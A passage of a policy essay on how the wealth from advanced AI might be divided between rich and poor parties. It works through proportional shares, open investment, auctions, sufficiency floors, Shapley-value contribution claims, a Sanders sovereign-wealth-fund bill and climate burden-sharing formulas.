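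A better argument for proportional shares is that they preserve the balance of power. If A and B each got 500 units, A would lose its nine-to-one advantage and might fear what B would do next. Forethought describes a deal in which two great powers grow in proportion and each retaliates if the other grows too fast. Such a deal can last if each side can observe the other's strength, no single breach would be decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. The difficulty of counting China's chips suggests that computing power would be hard to observe. A proportional deal also offers B little protection if A is already strong enough to defeat it.

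### Past wrongs and races for position

Suppose A took one of its 9 units from B, so that without the theft A would have 8 and B would have 2. If total wealth then grows a hundredfold and the parties split the surplus equally, the theft reduces B's share from 497 units to 496. If they instead divide everything in proportion to holdings, B gets 100 units rather than 200, so the theft of 1 unit leads to a loss of 100.

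Much of A's wealth may come from work, saving and invention, and A could reasonably ask to keep what it earned. But proportional shares give A gains on the stolen unit as well as on the other 8.

A permanent proportional rule would also stop poor countries from catching up. Normally B could narrow the gap by growing faster than A. A rule that always gives A nine units for every one B gets would preserve today's 36-fold gap per person as long as the populations stayed the same.

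A future reference date would reward stockpiling even if the surplus were split equally, but the rewards are much larger with proportional shares. If A added 1 unit to its 9, its share of the settlement would rise from 900 to 909, so it would be worth spending up to 9 units to acquire one. B would gain even more from adding 1 unit, which would raise its share from 100 to 182. Each side would also gain by destroying the other's wealth. If A destroyed half of B's unit, A's share would rise from 900 to 947.

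Using a past date avoids this, but the choice of date can change the shares substantially. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that draws on Epoch AI's data, puts the United States at 60–63% of the world's new computing power in each year from 2022 to 2024 and 78% in the first half of 2026. Using the 2026 figure instead of the earlier ones would add at least 150 units to the US share.

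Countries can also use regulation to change each other's capability. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies more than a small cluster's worth of computing power. According to ChinaTalk, the rule could significantly reduce China's supply of computing power if the department enforces it. The United States already has security reasons for such controls, but if shares were based on capability, every chip it kept from China would also increase the US share of the settlement.

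Periodic renegotiation would bring these incentives back. Forethought warns that when a fixed-term agreement is about to expire, both sides may race for a stronger position in the next round, which may cause the original deal to collapse.

### Do ratios matter once everyone is rich?

One reply, from Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, is that B's people could live well even if A kept its lead. This is true in the running example, where B's 800 people would share 100 units. That averages 0.125 units each, nearly three times what the average person in A has today.

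The reply depends on how much growth there is. If the total grew only tenfold, proportional shares would leave the average person in B with about 28% of what people in A have now. B would reach A's present standard only after 36-fold growth. The gap between India and the United States is similar. Output per person at market exchange rates is about $3,000 in India and $91,000 in the United States, so India would need roughly thirtyfold growth to reach the present American level, though lower prices in India make the real gap smaller.

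Bostrom considers a much larger expansion, in which some people own 1,000 galaxies and others own 10 solar systems. Even 10 solar systems would satisfy almost any desire that doesn't depend on having more than others. One owner of 1,000 galaxies could give everyone alive 10 solar systems by donating 0.1% of their holdings. But he points out that the expansion might not happen, that generous people and governments might behave differently afterwards, and that some people care about their relative position.

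Ratios also matter for things that growth can't multiply, such as political influence. If A and B both become a hundred times richer, A can still outbid B for these things as easily as before.

### Open Global Investment

Governments could let people buy shares instead of assigning them by treaty. Bostrom's Open Global Investment model would have one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and sell stock to investors around the world. Governments would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom thinks the present system already roughly resembles this model. In a preamble to a later version of his paper, he writes that he doesn't have very high conviction in the model and wants people to be able to compare it with other proposals.

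The model's main attraction is that it gives powerful people a reason to cooperate. Investors in a rival country could profit from an American company's success, so they might have less reason to sabotage it or join a dangerous race. American investors would have a reason to oppose nationalization. Bostrom also suggests putting some data centres abroad and giving several countries keys to them. The centres would keep running only if enough of those countries used their keys regularly. He doesn't expect any of this to make America's rivals give up their own AI projects at present.

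Bostrom also argues that open investment would be fairer than an AGI project owned by the US government, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Even if every American had an equal stake, ownership of a national project would have a worldwide Gini coefficient of about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global stock ownership.

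Both numbers are close to the maximum, and ownership of AI companies could be more concentrated than stock ownership in general. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but notes that governments and charities could buy shares for them and that taxes would spread some of the profits.

Control could be divided much less equally than profits. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares carry 1 vote each and shares in a special class carry 1,000. If one person held 1% of the company's shares, all in the special class, and everyone else held ordinary shares, that person would have 91% of the votes.

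Open investment could also give B less than proportional shares would. Suppose A and B can buy the entire stock of a company that will later produce the 1,000 units. If both invested everything they had, B would own 10% of the company and receive 100 units. But B's people need most of their 1 unit for food and can invest only 0.1, while A can invest 4.5 of its 9. B would then own about 2% and receive about 22 units.

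### Auctions or equal claims

Governments will face a similar choice when AI makes new resources valuable, such as sunlight in space or other stars. Forethought describes two ways to turn them into private property. A government could auction them or give every citizen an equal "star credit" that they can sell.

Auctions have worked for new kinds of property before. In the early twentieth century, nobody could own part of the radio spectrum. People treated the first serious proposal to auction it as a joke, but the first US spectrum auction raised more than $600 million, and later ones raised tens of billions.

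A fair auction turns present wealth into future ownership, because someone with twice as much money can buy twice as many stars. Sharing the proceeds equally may not correct this much when the resource is worth far more than all the money people have today. If A bids 4.5 units and B bids 0.1 for a resource that will yield 1,000, the auction raises only 4.6 units, and an equal split per person would give B's people about 3.7 of them. Letting bidders pay with a percentage of the resource's future income would raise more, and the public could keep receiving payments as that income grew.

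Equal claims avoid giving the rich an advantage at the start. With one claim for each of the 1,000 people, A would own 200 units and B would own 800. But this split depends on who hands out the claims. In Forethought's example, the United States gives credits only to its own citizens. If A did the same, B would get nothing.

Even a fair distribution may not last if people can sell their claims. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about stock markets, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A few insiders ended up with much of the wealth.

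The same could happen to B. If A offered 4 units for all 800 of B's claims, each person in B would receive four times what they already owned. Many might accept, especially if they needed the money urgently or doubted that the claims would ever be worth anything. If everyone did, A would own all 1,000 future units. The trade would be voluntary and everyone would have gained, but B would have sold 80% of the future units for less than half of A's present wealth.

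A government could reduce this risk by making the claims impossible to sell, but people then couldn't exchange them for something they valued more. Forethought suggests capping sales instead, for example at 10% of each person's claim. B's people could then sell at most 80 of their 800 units. Forethought also suggests testing whether sellers understand what they are giving up, and letting courts cancel trades that were clearly unwise when people made them.

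A cap would be hard on someone who needed to sell more to pay for food or medical treatment. If the claims paid a small income from the start, people would have less need to sell and could see that the claims were worth something.

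## What follows from equal headcount, need or having enough?

Negotiators could also base the division on each party's population and how well its people live, rather than on what the party owns. They might give everyone an equal share, give priority to those who are worse off, or make sure everyone has enough. All three rules would help B's people today, but with 1,000 units to divide, they can lead to very different results.

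### Equal shares per person

The case for equal shares starts from the luck of where people are born. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report that a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than one born in a high-income country. Many people think it unfair for some to be so much worse off than others through no fault of their own. If nobody has a special claim to the new resources (the people who built the AI may say they do), equal shares at least avoid adding to that unfairness.

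Under equal headcount, a party's share of the total equals its share of the population. A gets 200 units and B gets 800, or one unit per person. The average person in A ends up with 22 times as much as today, and the average person in B with 800 times as much.

With today's 10 units, the same rule would cut A's holdings from 9 units to 2. Because A gets a fifth of the total, the total has to reach 45 units, 4.5 times today's, for A to have at least 9. Equal shares are a Pareto improvement on today only once the total reaches that level, since until then B would gain at A's expense.

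For a party not to lose under an equal split per person, total resources must grow by a factor of its share of today's resources divided by its share of the population. The United States has 25.7% of world output at market exchange rates and 4.2% of world population, so world output would have to grow about sixfold. China's share of output is slightly smaller than its share of population, so it would not lose even without growth.

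These thresholds are averages, and the total would have to grow further before rich individuals stopped losing. If 20 owners in A hold 0.27 units each, as in the earlier example, they would be worse off until the total reached 270 units.

The rule also fails if A's fallback is more than 20% of what the two could have together. If A could produce 700 units alone, it would turn down a share of 200. The total would have to reach 3,500 units before A's fifth matched its fallback, and if AI raised the fallback as fast as the total, growth would never make A's share large enough.

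Equal shares also weaken A's incentive to produce more. Suppose A could raise the total by 30 units by spending 10 units of its own. It would get back only 6 of the 30, so it would lose 4 on an investment that produced a net gain of 20 overall.

### Priority to the worst off

In his 1991 lecture "Equality or Priority?", the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a problem with valuing equality for its own sake. If equality is good in itself, it would be in one way better if the rich lost their advantages, even if nobody else gained anything. Parfit described an alternative, on which a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is, regardless of how well off others are. He compared the worse off to people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

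To apply this view, we add up everyone's well-being but give more weight to gains at lower levels. If the total is fixed and everyone benefits equally from resources, the result is the same as equal shares, because moving a unit from a richer person to a poorer one always helps. The two views separate when the division affects how much there is to divide. Suppose A produces more when it can keep more:

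| Plan | Total units | Each person in A | Each person in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 600 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A keeps 40% | 1,000 | 2 | 0.75 |
| A keeps two thirds | 1,500 | 5 | 0.625 |

Someone who insisted on equality would choose the first plan, although everyone would be better off under the second. Parfit's view rules out the first plan, which partly answers the objection about incentives. Ranking the other two requires specifying how much priority the worse off should have.

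Under logarithmic utility, moving from the second plan to the third gives A's 200 people a combined 264 doublings and takes a combined 210 from B's 800 people, so the third plan wins if the poor get no priority. If a doubling for someone in B counts at least 1.26 times as much as a doubling for someone in A, the second plan wins. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the right weight is 1.1 or 2.

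The parties could also apply priority only to growth and let A keep its 9 units. B would then get the first 35 new units, which would raise its average to A's present 0.045 units per person. The total would then be 45, the same threshold as before, and the parties would divide any further growth equally per person. A would gain nothing from the first 35 new units, so it would have little reason to help produce them.

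### Having enough

Harry Frankfurt argued in a 1987 article, "Equality as a Moral Ideal", that it doesn't matter morally whether people have the same amount, as long as each has enough. In one of his examples, ten people each need five units of food or medicine to live, but there are only forty units. If they share equally, each gets four and everyone dies, whereas giving five units each to eight of them could save those eight.

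Very large gains from AI could provide enough for everyone, but the parties would have to agree on what "enough" means. Frankfurt thought a person has enough money when it is reasonable for them to be content with no more, but a treaty would need a standard that is easier to check.

One candidate for "enough" is $3 a day. About a tenth of the world's people live on less than that, according to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh. Giving $3 a day to all 8.3 billion people would cost about $9 trillion a year, or 7% of world output at market exchange rates. Topping up only the people below the line would cost much less. In the running example, a more generous candidate is A's present average, and providing it to all 1,000 people would take 45 units.

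The line could also move. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest that if AI makes better health and education easier to provide, people's basic rights may come to include more of both. If the line moved, B would not be stuck with an outdated standard, but A might worry that it had made an open-ended commitment.

Once everyone has 0.045 units, 955 of the 1,000 units remain, and Frankfurt's view gives no reason to prefer one division of them to another. A could take all 955, which would leave the average person in A with 107 times as much as the average person in B, compared with 36 times today.

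This may be tolerable if B's people have everything they need and A can't use its wealth to dominate them. But Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that although claims based on need end once people's needs are met, being born in a poor country remains unfair as long as birthplace affects people's prospects.

### A floor first, then the rest

The parties could use sufficiency for the first units and another rule for the remainder. If *f* is the floor per person and A gets a fraction *r* of the remainder, A's share is

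200*f* + *r*(1,000 − 1,000*f*)

The table shows A's share first in each pair.

| How the parties divide the remainder | Floor of 0.045 units | Floor of 0.5 units |
|---|---|---|
| Equally per person | 200 and 800 | 200 and 800 |
| Equally between A and B | 486.5 and 513.5 | 350 and 650 |
| In proportion to today's holdings | 868.5 and 131.5 | 550 and 450 |
| All to A | 964 and 36 | 600 and 400 |

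If the floor is low, the second rule determines most of the outcome. The level of the floor matters most when that rule would give most of the remainder to A, so B should bargain hardest over the floor in that case.

Floors are easier to reconcile with a strong fallback than equal shares are. If A can produce 700 units alone and the remainder is divided according to today's holdings, A will accept any floor up to about 0.286 units per person. That maximum floor is more than six times what the average person in A has now, and it gives B 300 units.

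A fixed floor also weakens incentives less, because it doesn't rise when A produces more. If A spends 10 units to add 30 to the total, it now keeps 27 of the 30, for a net gain of 17.

The floor also protects B if growth is lower than expected. With a total of only 100 units, proportional shares alone would give B 10 units, but a floor of 0.045 per person would raise B's share to 41.5. A floor of 0.5 per person would require 500 units, more than the parties would have.

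### Do these claims cross borders?

People who accept a floor for their fellow citizens may not think they owe one to foreigners. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that some philosophers, following Robert Nozick, doubt that anyone has a duty to help a victim of bad luck unless they caused the harm or share institutions with the victim.

One reply is that people already share global institutions. Rules on trade, investment and property affect people everywhere, powerful states enforce them, and hardly anyone can opt out. This seems a good reason to think some duties cross borders, but it doesn't show that everyone is entitled to an equal share. Several philosophers who accept duties of global justice favour weaker principles, such as sufficiency, between countries than within them. A guaranteed minimum may therefore attract support from people who would reject equal shares.

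It also has to be clear who pays. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe one view on which B's own government has the first duty to its people, and if it fails, the duty passes to richer countries or other capable actors. On another view, everyone, including AI developers, has the duty from the start but has some choice about how to fulfil it. On either view, those who can help may have to do more when others do nothing. A settlement could avoid much of this argument by stating who pays and how much.

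### Could AI pay for a universal income?

*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025) models how capable AI would have to be to fund payments of $12,000 a year to every American adult, which would total about 11% of US output. Nayebi assumes that AI can automate 42% of tasks and creates no new ones. The model tests what governments could afford, and Nayebi does not offer it as a forecast.

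The government can afford the payment if

*b* ≤ Θ(1 − *c*)*R*

where *b* is the payment as a share of output, *R* is the share of output that goes to owners of automated capital, *c* is the fraction of that income spent on running AI and complying with regulations, and Θ is the fraction of the rest that the public captures through taxes or ownership. In the model, *R* rises as AI becomes more productive at the tasks it automates.

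Nayebi sets *c* at 60% and Θ at 14.5%, based on the effective US federal corporate tax rate. The threshold in the model is then 5.6 times today's productivity on automated tasks. If the public captured 33%, the threshold would fall to 3.2 times. For a payment of 5% of output, the threshold would be 3.3 times at the lower capture rate and 1.9 times at the higher one.

The 5.6 figure is impossible under the model's own assumptions. If the public captures 14.5% of the 40% left after costs, it gets 5.8% of AI income. Raising 11% of output that way would require AI income to be 190% of output, but it cannot exceed 100%. With costs at 60%, the public would have to capture at least 27.5%, however capable AI became. Capturing 33% would be enough only if owners of automated capital received 83% of the country's output.

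The model's equation for output is also flawed, because with the values Nayebi uses, making AI more capable while holding capital and labour fixed reduces total output. The exact thresholds therefore deserve little weight. The budget arithmetic still supports Nayebi's main conclusion that better AI alone will not fund large payments if governments capture little of the income.

Raising the official tax rate may not bring in more revenue because, as Nayebi points out, companies may invest less, move, or book their profits elsewhere. Countries that mainly import AI services would find those profits especially hard to tax. Nayebi also argues that the country taxing an AI company does not have the only legitimate claim to its profits, since workers, data and resources in other countries may have helped create them. If the world shared 11% of its present output equally, each person would get about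 $1,600 a year.

### What is on offer now

Current international proposals are far smaller. In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power. Anews quotes him as saying this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. The same sum would cover a worldwide floor of $3 a day for about three hours, though the fund is meant to build countries' capacity to use AI, not to pay people an income.

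The UN had already considered how to raise the money. Under one option, described in Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, large technology platforms would voluntarily contribute 0.01–0.05% of relevant transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion of transactions. In late November the fund was still a proposal, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), and Guterres was due to leave office at the end of December.

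Other proposals would provide a minimum in kind. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at a November summit in Barbados wanted countries to have a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of chips. Computing power alone may not be enough. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* warns that AI performs much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that its safety protections are easier to bypass in some of them.

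*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), considers a wider range of options. Countries could share access to AI systems, some of the money those systems earn, or inputs such as computing power. The paper's reasons for sharing include economic development, giving poorer countries more control over their own technology, and winning partners for agreements on AI governance. The last reason could appeal to a government that rejects every moral argument for a floor.

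Self-interest also affects the form of help. The United Arab Emirates has a $1 billion initiative to support AI projects in Africa, but Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026) reports that the office involved finances Emirati exporters, sometimes by lending to governments that buy from them. If A lent to B on those terms, B would have to spend the money on A's products and repay it, so B would gain much less than from a grant of the same size.

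## What do contribution and shared knowledge entitle people to?

Equal shares and guaranteed floors pay people whether or not they helped to produce the new wealth. The engineers and investors who built the AI may think this unfair, and so may the writers whose books it learned from.

People can base claims to the wealth on where it came from in different ways. One claim is that people should get what they add to the total. Another is that they should be rewarded for their work or the risks they took, which may have little to do with what they added, since a researcher can work hard for ten years and discover nothing. A third is that everyone alive should share in the new wealth because much of it comes from knowledge that earlier generations left behind.

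### How much does each contributor add?

Suppose a laboratory uses public knowledge to build an AI system worth 100 units. The laboratory could build nothing without the knowledge, and the knowledge produces nothing without a laboratory. Each therefore adds 100 units to the other, so paying for both contributions in full would cost 200 units.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953. A contributor's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the total when contributors join one at a time, averaged over every possible order of joining. Here, whichever of the laboratory and the knowledge joins first adds nothing, and the other then adds 100. Each joins second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets 50.

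Now suppose two laboratories, X and Y, could each build the same system, and having both is no better than having one. There are six possible orders:

| Order of joining | X adds | Y adds | Knowledge adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, knowledge | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Y, X, knowledge | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| X, knowledge, Y | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Y, knowledge, X | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Knowledge, X, Y | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge, Y, X | 0 | 100 | 0 |
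| Average | 17 | 17 | 67 |

The two laboratories together get 33 units, less than the single laboratory got, because either can replace the other. With ten interchangeable laboratories, the knowledge would get 91 units and each laboratory less than 1. If X could produce 100 units and Y only 80, X would still get more than Y, with about 23 units to Y's 13, and the knowledge would get 63.

For *n* contributors, the Shapley value of contributor *i* is

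φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *v*(*S*) is what a group *S* can produce, |*S*| is its size, and the sum covers every group that leaves out *i*. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of *S* join before *i*. Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties: the shares add up to the total, contributors who add the same amounts get the same share, a contributor who never adds anything gets nothing, and the shares from two separate projects add up to the shares from both taken together.

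These examples assume that someone could withhold the knowledge. If a single laboratory can use public knowledge without permission, it can produce the 100 units by itself, so its Shapley value is 100. People must therefore decide whether the public has a right to withhold the knowledge or charge for it before they can calculate the shares, and that right is most of what they are arguing about.

### One writer among millions

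Suppose the public does have that right, and the knowledge consists of the work of a million writers. To build the system, the laboratory needs the work of any 100,000 of them. It loses nothing if one writer withdraws, because it has plenty of others, but it can't build the system if they all withdraw.

The Shapley value gives each writer slightly more than nothing, about 0.00001 units, because in a few of the possible orders of joining she is the one who brings the number of writers to 100,000 after the laboratory has joined. Together the writers get about 10 units out of 100, and the laboratory gets the other 90. If the writers formed a union that joined or stayed out as a whole, they would get 50. If the laboratory needed all one million writers, each would be as indispensable as the laboratory, and together they would get almost everything.

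The answer therefore depends on how easily one writer's work can replace another's, and on whether we count the writers as one party or as a million separate parties.

### Paying people for their data

Technology companies usually treat data as capital, which they create by observing their users. In "Should We Treat Data as Labor?" (2018), Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra and four other researchers suggested treating it at least partly as labour, so that the people who produce useful data are paid for it. This would strengthen the writers' position. Because a few large companies buy most of the data, the researchers thought individuals would need help from competition, regulation or a "data labor movement".

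Wages for data would give people a reason to produce more and better data, which a payment for old books cannot do. But the wages would go mainly to people who write a lot. If A's 200 people wrote 90% of the text that an AI system learned from, A would get 90 out of 100 units of data wages and B would get 10. If each person had an equal claim instead, A would get 20 and B 80.

Someone would also have to measure what each piece of data is worth. *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All*, a proposal from the basic income campaign group Equal Right, would avoid this by charging AI companies a royalty on the human-made content they train on and paying it into a common fund. The royalty resembles compulsory licensing in music, where anyone may use a song for a set fee, except that the money would not go to the individual creators.

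### From shared land to shared knowledge

Thomas Paine made an early argument for a common fund in *Agrarian Justice* (1797). He distinguished natural property, such as earth, air and water, from property that people create. He thought everyone was born with a claim to natural property, but that equality in created property was impossible because people don't all contribute the same amount.

Farming made the two kinds hard to separate, because nobody can remove the improvements from a field. In *Agrarian Justice*, Paine argued that landowners own only the improvements and owe the community a "ground-rent" for the land itself. He wanted to use this rent to pay everyone £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50.

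Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, applied a similar argument to knowledge. In a comment on basic income, reprinted in NJFAC's *A Basic Income for All*, he attributed about 90% of income in rich societies to "social capital", largely stored knowledge and social connections. He inferred this from the gap between the richest and poorest countries, reasoning that if people in a rich country earn ten times as much as people in a poor one, most of the difference must come from the society around them.

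Simon thought this could morally justify a 90% income tax. He suggested that a 70% tax in the United States would fund all government programmes and pay every inhabitant about $8,000 a year.

The comparison between countries doesn't show that social capital deserves 90% of the credit. Suppose workers produce 10 units without it and 100 with it. Adding social capital to the workers then raises output by 90 units, but social capital produces nothing without workers, so by the same reasoning the workers add all 100. The Shapley value gives 55 units to the workers and 45 to social capital, which would still be a large common share.

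Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly argued in their book *Unjust Deserts* (2008) that inherited knowledge accounts for most of what a modern economy produces, so people who make fortunes by adding a little to that knowledge cannot claim to have earned the whole result. The AI Pledge for Humanity, a public statement with more than 1,000 signatories, applies this argument to AI and calls a universal basic income "the rightful dividend from our shared technological inheritance".

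In the running example, suppose the settlement creates 990 new units, A owns the only laboratory, and all 1,000 people have an equal claim to the knowledge's share. The laboratory and the knowledge are each allotted 495 units. With what the parties already have today, A ends up with 603 units and B with 397. If A instead had two competing, interchangeable laboratories, A would end up with 471 and B with 529. A could then gain 132 units by merging its laboratories, even if the merger produced nothing new.

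### Does using knowledge create a debt?

Paine was asking for compensation, because other people can no longer use a field once someone fences it off. Everyone can still read an encyclopedia after a laboratory trains an AI system on it, so sharing the gains from knowledge needs a different reason. Simon offers one, since his argument is about who earned the gains and doesn't require anyone to have lost anything.

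Some people do lose. For example, a translator's published work may help train the system that replaces her. That is a reason to compensate translators, but it doesn't determine how much everyone else should receive.

Another reply is that many people published their work for anyone to use. Someone who gives away a recipe has little ground to demand a share of a restaurant's profits later. This reply doesn't cover authors who never gave permission, or who gave it on conditions such as being credited. If companies broke those conditions or took work without asking, they owe those authors something. A copyright violation would not by itself give people who wrote nothing an equal claim.

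Investors can reply that they risked their money. Suppose A spends 5 of its 9 units on a project with a one-in-five chance of producing 1,000 units and no return otherwise. To break even on average, A needs to receive 25 units if the project succeeds. If A has logarithmic utility, and so worries more about losing what it has, it needs about 227. In both cases, compensation for risk explains only part of the 1,000 units. Effort also explains only part of such a gain, because an engineer whose work produces a thousand times as much has not worked a thousand times as hard.

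If the project could produce only 40 units, a 50% tax would leave A with 20, too little to justify the risk even under linear utility. A would not invest, and nobody would get anything. A high tax is therefore safer when successes are enormous, but governments have to set it before they know how large the successes will be. They could instead wait to tax until after a success, but later investors would then expect the same treatment.

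The inheritance argument also leaves it unclear who is owed. Newton's discoveries helped make AI possible, but he can't be paid, and nobody alive has a special claim to speak for him. Alperovitz and Daly conclude that such knowledge belongs to everyone, but one could also conclude that it belongs to nobody, so anyone may use it and keep the results.

To choose between these conclusions, we need a further principle, such as the view that nobody should be much worse off because of luck. Someone who accepts that principle already has a reason to share the gains, so the inheritance argument mainly weakens the laboratories' reply that they earned all the gains themselves. Future people are heirs too, so the present generation couldn't claim the whole inheritance even if everyone agreed that it was common property.

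### Bernie Sanders's bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, put the inheritance argument into a bill in June 2026. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he compares AI with oil, whose revenue Norway and Alaska use to benefit their residents. He argues that AI depends on a far more valuable public resource, "the accumulated knowledge, creativity and labor of mankind", and that AI companies have "essentially stolen" the creative work of millions of people.

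The US Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require companies to pay a one-time 50% tax in newly issued stock. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the US Treasury, leaving its existing owners with half the company. If it later issued 20 shares to employees or investors, it would have to give the Treasury another 20. The tax would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI services, AI data centres, the computing equipment they use, or advanced robotics. A public fund would hold the shares, and a seven-member commission would vote them.

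According to a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the fund would be worth about $7 trillion. A 5% annual payout would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American. The payment isn't guaranteed, because Congress would have to approve the spending and could use some or all of the money for services such as health care. Like Anthropic's fund, this one would be short of cash unless it sold stock or the companies paid dividends.

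Sanders told the AP that the public would not lose money even if AI stocks crashed (*Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI*, 2026). The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but if they lost half their value, the yearly payment would also fall by half, to about $500. Investors have a stronger complaint, because they bear the full loss when an AI company fails before reaching $200 million in sales, but the public would take half of each company that passes that point.

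The companies the bill covers also don't match its justification well. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026; the payment would be yearly, despite the headline) points out that Nvidia, Tesla and Dell would have to hand over stock too. A company that makes servers hasn't trained a model on anyone's novels. It has benefited from generations of science and engineering, but so have drug companies and farms. Simon's argument would apply to all of them, and he proposed a tax on all income.

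A claim to part of the gains also need not be a claim to stock. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, prefer taxes, such as a tax on data centres' energy use. They argue that Norway's investments in oil companies have made it slower to act on climate change, and Altman's plan would create the same kind of conflict of interest.

BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor for the bill and no action since 18 June, when the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. That may improve the bill's chances, but bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress begins in January, so Sanders would have to introduce it again. HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american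 Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională* reports that next year he plans to reintroduce a different bill that would pause the development of advanced AI.

### Why would only Americans get paid?

Sanders writes in the bill's findings that AI comes from "humanity's collective intelligence" and that its wealth "must benefit humanity". But the direct payments would go to "the American people". If the fund divided the same $350 billion equally among everyone in the world, each person would get about $42 a year.

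The comparison with oil doesn't justify the restriction. Alaska can pay its own residents because the oil revenue belongs to the state, but the world's books and scientific discoveries don't belong to the United States. Equal Right also points out that workers in other countries may lose their jobs to AI.

A better defence is that Americans contributed something extra. Their taxes paid for some of the research behind AI, and their courts and power grids support the companies. These contributions are reasons for Americans to get more than other people, but they don't cancel the claim that everyone has as an heir to shared knowledge. If Congress attributed half of the payout to American contributions and half to shared knowledge, each American would get about $520 a year and everyone else about $21.

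Congress may also begin at home for a practical reason: it can tax companies within its reach and already has ways to pay Americans, while a worldwide payment would require other governments to help. Each country could instead tax its own AI companies. Paine wanted to create a national fund "in every nation", according to the full title of *Agrarian Justice*. That could work for land because every nation has some, but most nations have no large AI company to tax. Their people would get nothing from separate national funds, however much of the shared knowledge came from them.

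## What do climate burden-sharing formulas teach about dividing AI gains?

A worldwide fund would need a formula for dividing the gains among countries. Climate negotiators have argued about such formulas since the early 1990s. They have tried to divide both a benefit, the right to emit greenhouse gases, and a burden, the cost of cutting emissions.

### The main formulas

Global warming rises roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide people have emitted since industrialization, so limiting warming requires limiting total emissions. Raupach and Davis (2014), in *Sharing a quota on cumulative carbon emissions*, treat the emissions that remain under that limit as a quota for countries to share. They estimate that from 2013 onwards the world could emit 1,400 billion tonnes from fossil fuels and industry and still have an even chance of keeping warming to 2°C.

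Let *f* and *p* be a country's current emissions and population, and let *F* and *P* be the world totals.

- Under grandfathering, the country's share of the quota is *f*/*F*.
- Under equal shares per person, it is *p*/*P*.
- Under contraction and convergence, the world's yearly allowance shrinks while each country's share of it moves from *f*/*F* to *p*/*P*. If the move takes *T* years and proceeds evenly, the share after *t* years is (1 − *t*/*T*) × *f*/*F* + (*t*/*T*) × *p*/*P*.

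Contraction and convergence would work differently for AI, because the total would be growing. Suppose the 1,000 units arrive over eight years, and A's share of each year's units falls ten points a year, from 90% (its share of today's resources) to 20% (its share of the population). If the same amount arrives every year, A gets 550 units. If the amount halves every year, A gets 803, because most units arrive while its share is still high. If the amount doubles every year, A gets 297.

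Historical responsibility also counts what countries emitted in the past. If the world has emitted *H* since some starting date and the country has emitted *h*, its remaining quota is

*s*(*H* + *Q*) − *h*

where *Q* is the quota left for the world and *s* is the country's share under another rule, such as equal shares per person. The result can be negative. Suppose A's people have already used up 300 units from earlier AI systems and B's people have had none. A fifth of the combined 1,300 units is 260, so A would get nothing from the next 1,000 and would owe B 40. Raupach and Davis find that the past emissions of developed regions similarly approach or even exceed their whole allocation.

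Other formulas divide the cost of cutting emissions. *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations* (Lange, Löschel and colleagues, 2009) describes two. The polluter-pays rule divides the cost in proportion to emissions, so a country with 10% of the world's emissions pays 10% of the cost. The ability-to-pay rule divides it in proportion to economic output.

The Greenhouse Development Rights framework, which Baer, Fieldman and colleagues (2008), in *Greenhouse Development Rights*, proposed, combines responsibility with ability to pay but exempts income and emissions below a "development threshold". The project's website, Greenhouse Development Rights (2012), explains that this relieves people "still striving for a decent standard of welfare". The usual form of its index is

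*a* × *R* + (1 − *a*) × *C*

where *R* is a country's share of the world's emissions above the threshold since a chosen year, *C* is its share of the world's income above the threshold, and *a* is the weight on responsibility.

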